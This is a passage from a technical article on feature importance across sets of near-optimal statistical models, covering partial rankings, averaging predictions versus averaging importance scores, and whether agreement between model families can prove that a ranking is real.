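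On four simulated problems, the method and four simpler ones, including importance clouds and three versions of random forest importance, all separated every relevant input from the irrelevant ones. The method was better at estimating the size of the scores. Its ranges contained the importance of the true function in 95% of the tests on new data, while the alternatives almost always missed it for at least one input. Its ranges also overlapped more across 50 new tables from the same source. On the problems with noise, their median similarity was 0.69, against less than 0.55 for importance clouds and model class reliance. Wider ranges overlap more easily, so width may explain part of this advantage.

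The distribution is easy to overread. Donnelly and colleagues applied it to cells infected with HIV and found that a little-studied gene, LINC00486, had a 78.4% probability of positive importance, the highest of 100 genes. They present this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. But in 96.2% of the resamples, its range of importance included zero, so nearly every resample had good trees that barely used the gene. The 78.4% is a share of good trees, so it also depends on how many slightly different trees happen to use the gene.

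The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that models with nearly the same error as the true function also have nearly the same importances, and near-copies among the inputs can break that assumption. The method also needs a complete list of the good models. In 2023 this was possible only for small decision trees, linear models and close relatives such as logistic regression, and not for forests, boosted trees and networks, whose rankings cause most of the trouble.

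### Rankings with gaps

A full ranking orders every pair of inputs, even when good models disagree about the pair. In *Partial Order in Chaos*, Laberge and colleagues (2023) order a pair only if every good model agrees on which input is more important, and leave the rest unordered. They computed these partial orders for additive models, kernel ridge regression and random forests.

Dong and Rudin's data on coffee-shop coupons show what this looks like. They used logistic regressions to predict whether a driver would accept a coupon, and reported the range of importance ratios for seven inputs:

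| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Never drinks coffee | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| Has no urgent destination | 1.06 | 1.16 |
| Shop lies in the same direction | 1.03 | 1.07 |
| Coupon expires within a day | 1.00 | 1.06 |
| Driving with friends | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Male | 1.00 | 1.01 |
| Sunny weather | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the ranges of two inputs do not overlap, all the good models must rank them in the same order. Drinking coffee therefore ranks above the six other inputs. Urgency and direction both rank above company, sex and weather, but the ranges don't determine which of the two ranks higher. In total, the ranges determine the order of at least 12 of the 21 pairs of inputs.

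The true number may be higher, because good models can agree on a pair even if its ranges overlap. In the four-input example with a 1% margin, the range for $x_2$ reaches 2.49 and the range for $x_3$ starts at 2.22. These ranges overlap, but the cloud shows that every model within 1% of the best ranks $x_3$ above $x_2$. A model with $x_2$ at its maximum importance and $x_3$ at its minimum would exceed the margin.

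The same calculation gives the largest margin within which all models rank a given pair the same way. They all rank $x_3$ above $x_1$ up to a margin of 4.0%, $x_3$ above $x_2$ up to 1.5%, and $x_2$ above $x_1$ up to 0.8%. No margin orders $x_3$ and $x_4$, because they tie. The best additive model, whose squared error is 7% above the minimum, and the best linear model, at 10%, both rank $x_1$ above $x_3$. This is consistent with the 4% limit, since both models lie outside it. These thresholds hold for functions of any form, but only because the inputs are independent. If some inputs are copies of others, models with identical errors can rank them in completely different ways, however small the margin.

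### Averaging models or averaging importances

An analyst who still wants a single ranking can pool models, either by averaging their importance scores or by averaging their predictions and then scoring the combined model. Paillard and colleagues find that averaging the predictions is usually better. They show that the error of an estimated leave-one-out importance is the excess error of the reduced model minus that of the full model, plus sampling noise, which matches Zhao and Williamson's identity. Averaging predictions reduces the excess error because the mistakes of different models partly cancel, while averaging scores reduces the noise but leaves the typical excess error unchanged.

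For $B$ models whose predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with each other, they derive that averaging first multiplies the error in the importance by

$$\rho+\frac{1-\rho}{B}.$$

Suppose each network overfits an irrelevant input so much that removing it lowers the error by 0.1. The input then scores −0.1 instead of 0. Averaging the scores of ten such networks still gives about −0.1, but averaging their predictions before scoring gives about −0.055 if the predictions correlate at 0.5. The formula applies to errors that vary from model to model, and it assumes that systematic errors cancel between the full and reduced models. They may not cancel when a model family cannot represent the true function. For example, an average of a thousand linear models is still linear and still gives $x_2$ a score of zero.

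Paillard and colleagues ran experiments on three standard test functions with 20 inputs and noise as large as the signal. They trained trees and networks with three hidden layers on resampled cases, repeating each setting with 100 random seeds. They used the importance estimated from 100,000 cases as the reference value. With 512 cases, averaging the networks before computing importance gave a smaller error on all three functions than averaging their importance scores, and it separated relevant from irrelevant inputs better. Averaging the scores sometimes produced less variable values, but these were consistently wrong, and the total error was higher.

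The advantage was larger when the models differed in their training cases than when they differed only in their random seeds. It also held in a wider table with 100 inputs and for a pretrained tabular model. The advantage nearly vanished for conditional permutation importance, and Paillard and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for ordinary permutation importance. Both measures apply one model to the original and the shuffled cases, which already cancels much of that model's excess error.

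They also predicted the body mass index of 46,382 people from 50 blood proteins, chosen from 2,922 for having the strongest linear associations. Ten boosted-tree models explained 54% of the variance on average, and their combination explained 62%. Both kinds of averaging found well-known markers of body fat, such as the hormone leptin. Only the combined model gave clear importance to IGFBP-1 and IGFBP-2, two proteins that bind insulin-like growth factors and have known links to insulin and obesity. This supports the method, but known biology is a weak test of a ranking because researchers can find a plausible link for many proteins.

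### Should weaker models have a vote?

All these ensembles contained models of one family, and on the test functions both families could learn the truth almost perfectly from enough data. Pooling across families is riskier, because some families can't learn it at all. In the four-input example, one can pool the best linear model, the best additive model and the true function in several ways, using leave-one-out importance:

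| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ and $x_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic importance | 0.33 | 0.80 | 1.78 |
| Importance of the averaged model | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Average of the three importances | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Average rank (1 is the most important) | 2.33 | 2.33 | 2.67 |

Averaging the predictions comes closest to the truth, and averaging the importances still gets the order right. Averaging the ranks puts the two most important inputs last. A majority vote also fails, because two of the three models rank $x_1$ above $x_3$. Those two models are wrong for the same reason, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent evidence.

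The electrospinning study weighted all 21 models equally in its averages, including the neural networks that predicted worst. A better rule is to include a model only if adding it to the average lowers the error on held-out cases. A weak model can pass this test, since a smooth kernel model and a forest make different mistakes and their average may predict better than either. In the example above, with enough data, the best average would put all its weight on the true function. With 96 cases, the held-out errors are noisy, so this test can select the wrong models.

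A partial order needs a stricter rule for including models than an average does. One bad model can shift an average only a little, but it can remove any comparison from a partial order by disagreeing with the other models. The margin determines which models are included, and it should be measured from one reference model for all the families. If each family had its own reference, the best linear model would always be included, however badly it predicted.

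### What agreement can prove

Agreement between model families is stronger evidence that a ranking belongs to the data than agreement within one family, but its strength depends on how the families differ. All 21 electrospinning models, from linear to nearest-neighbour, ranked concentration first, so the form of any one model is unlikely to have produced the result. Agreement between linear regression and ridge regression adds almost nothing because both are linear models.

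Different model families can make the same error. A linear model and an additive model both give $x_3$ and $x_4$ no importance. If the table also had hundreds of irrelevant columns, a greedy forest would probably miss the two inputs as well, because neither has an effect on its own. All three families would then rank the most important inputs at the bottom.

When all the models being compared share an error, more data can make that error look more certain. Fisher and colleagues simulated an outcome that depended on two inputs with increasing curvature, and tried to bound each input's importance to the true function using only linear models. Their ranges, meant to contain the true importance 95% of the time, were reliable under mild and moderate curvature, where ordinary intervals from single linear models began to fail. Under strong curvature both failed, mainly because no good linear model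 relied on the inputs as much as the true function did. Larger samples generally made the failures worse, since the intervals narrowed around the wrong values.

Some errors in the data itself carry over to the rankings from every model family, and to the intrinsic ranking too. Suppose that $y=a+b$, where $a$ and $b$ are independent causes with variance 1, but the column for $a$ also contains measurement noise with variance 1. The best possible predictor gives that column half weight, and its intrinsic importance is 0.5, against 1 for $b$. Any model that learns the data well will rank $b$ above $a$, although the two causes contribute equally to the outcome.
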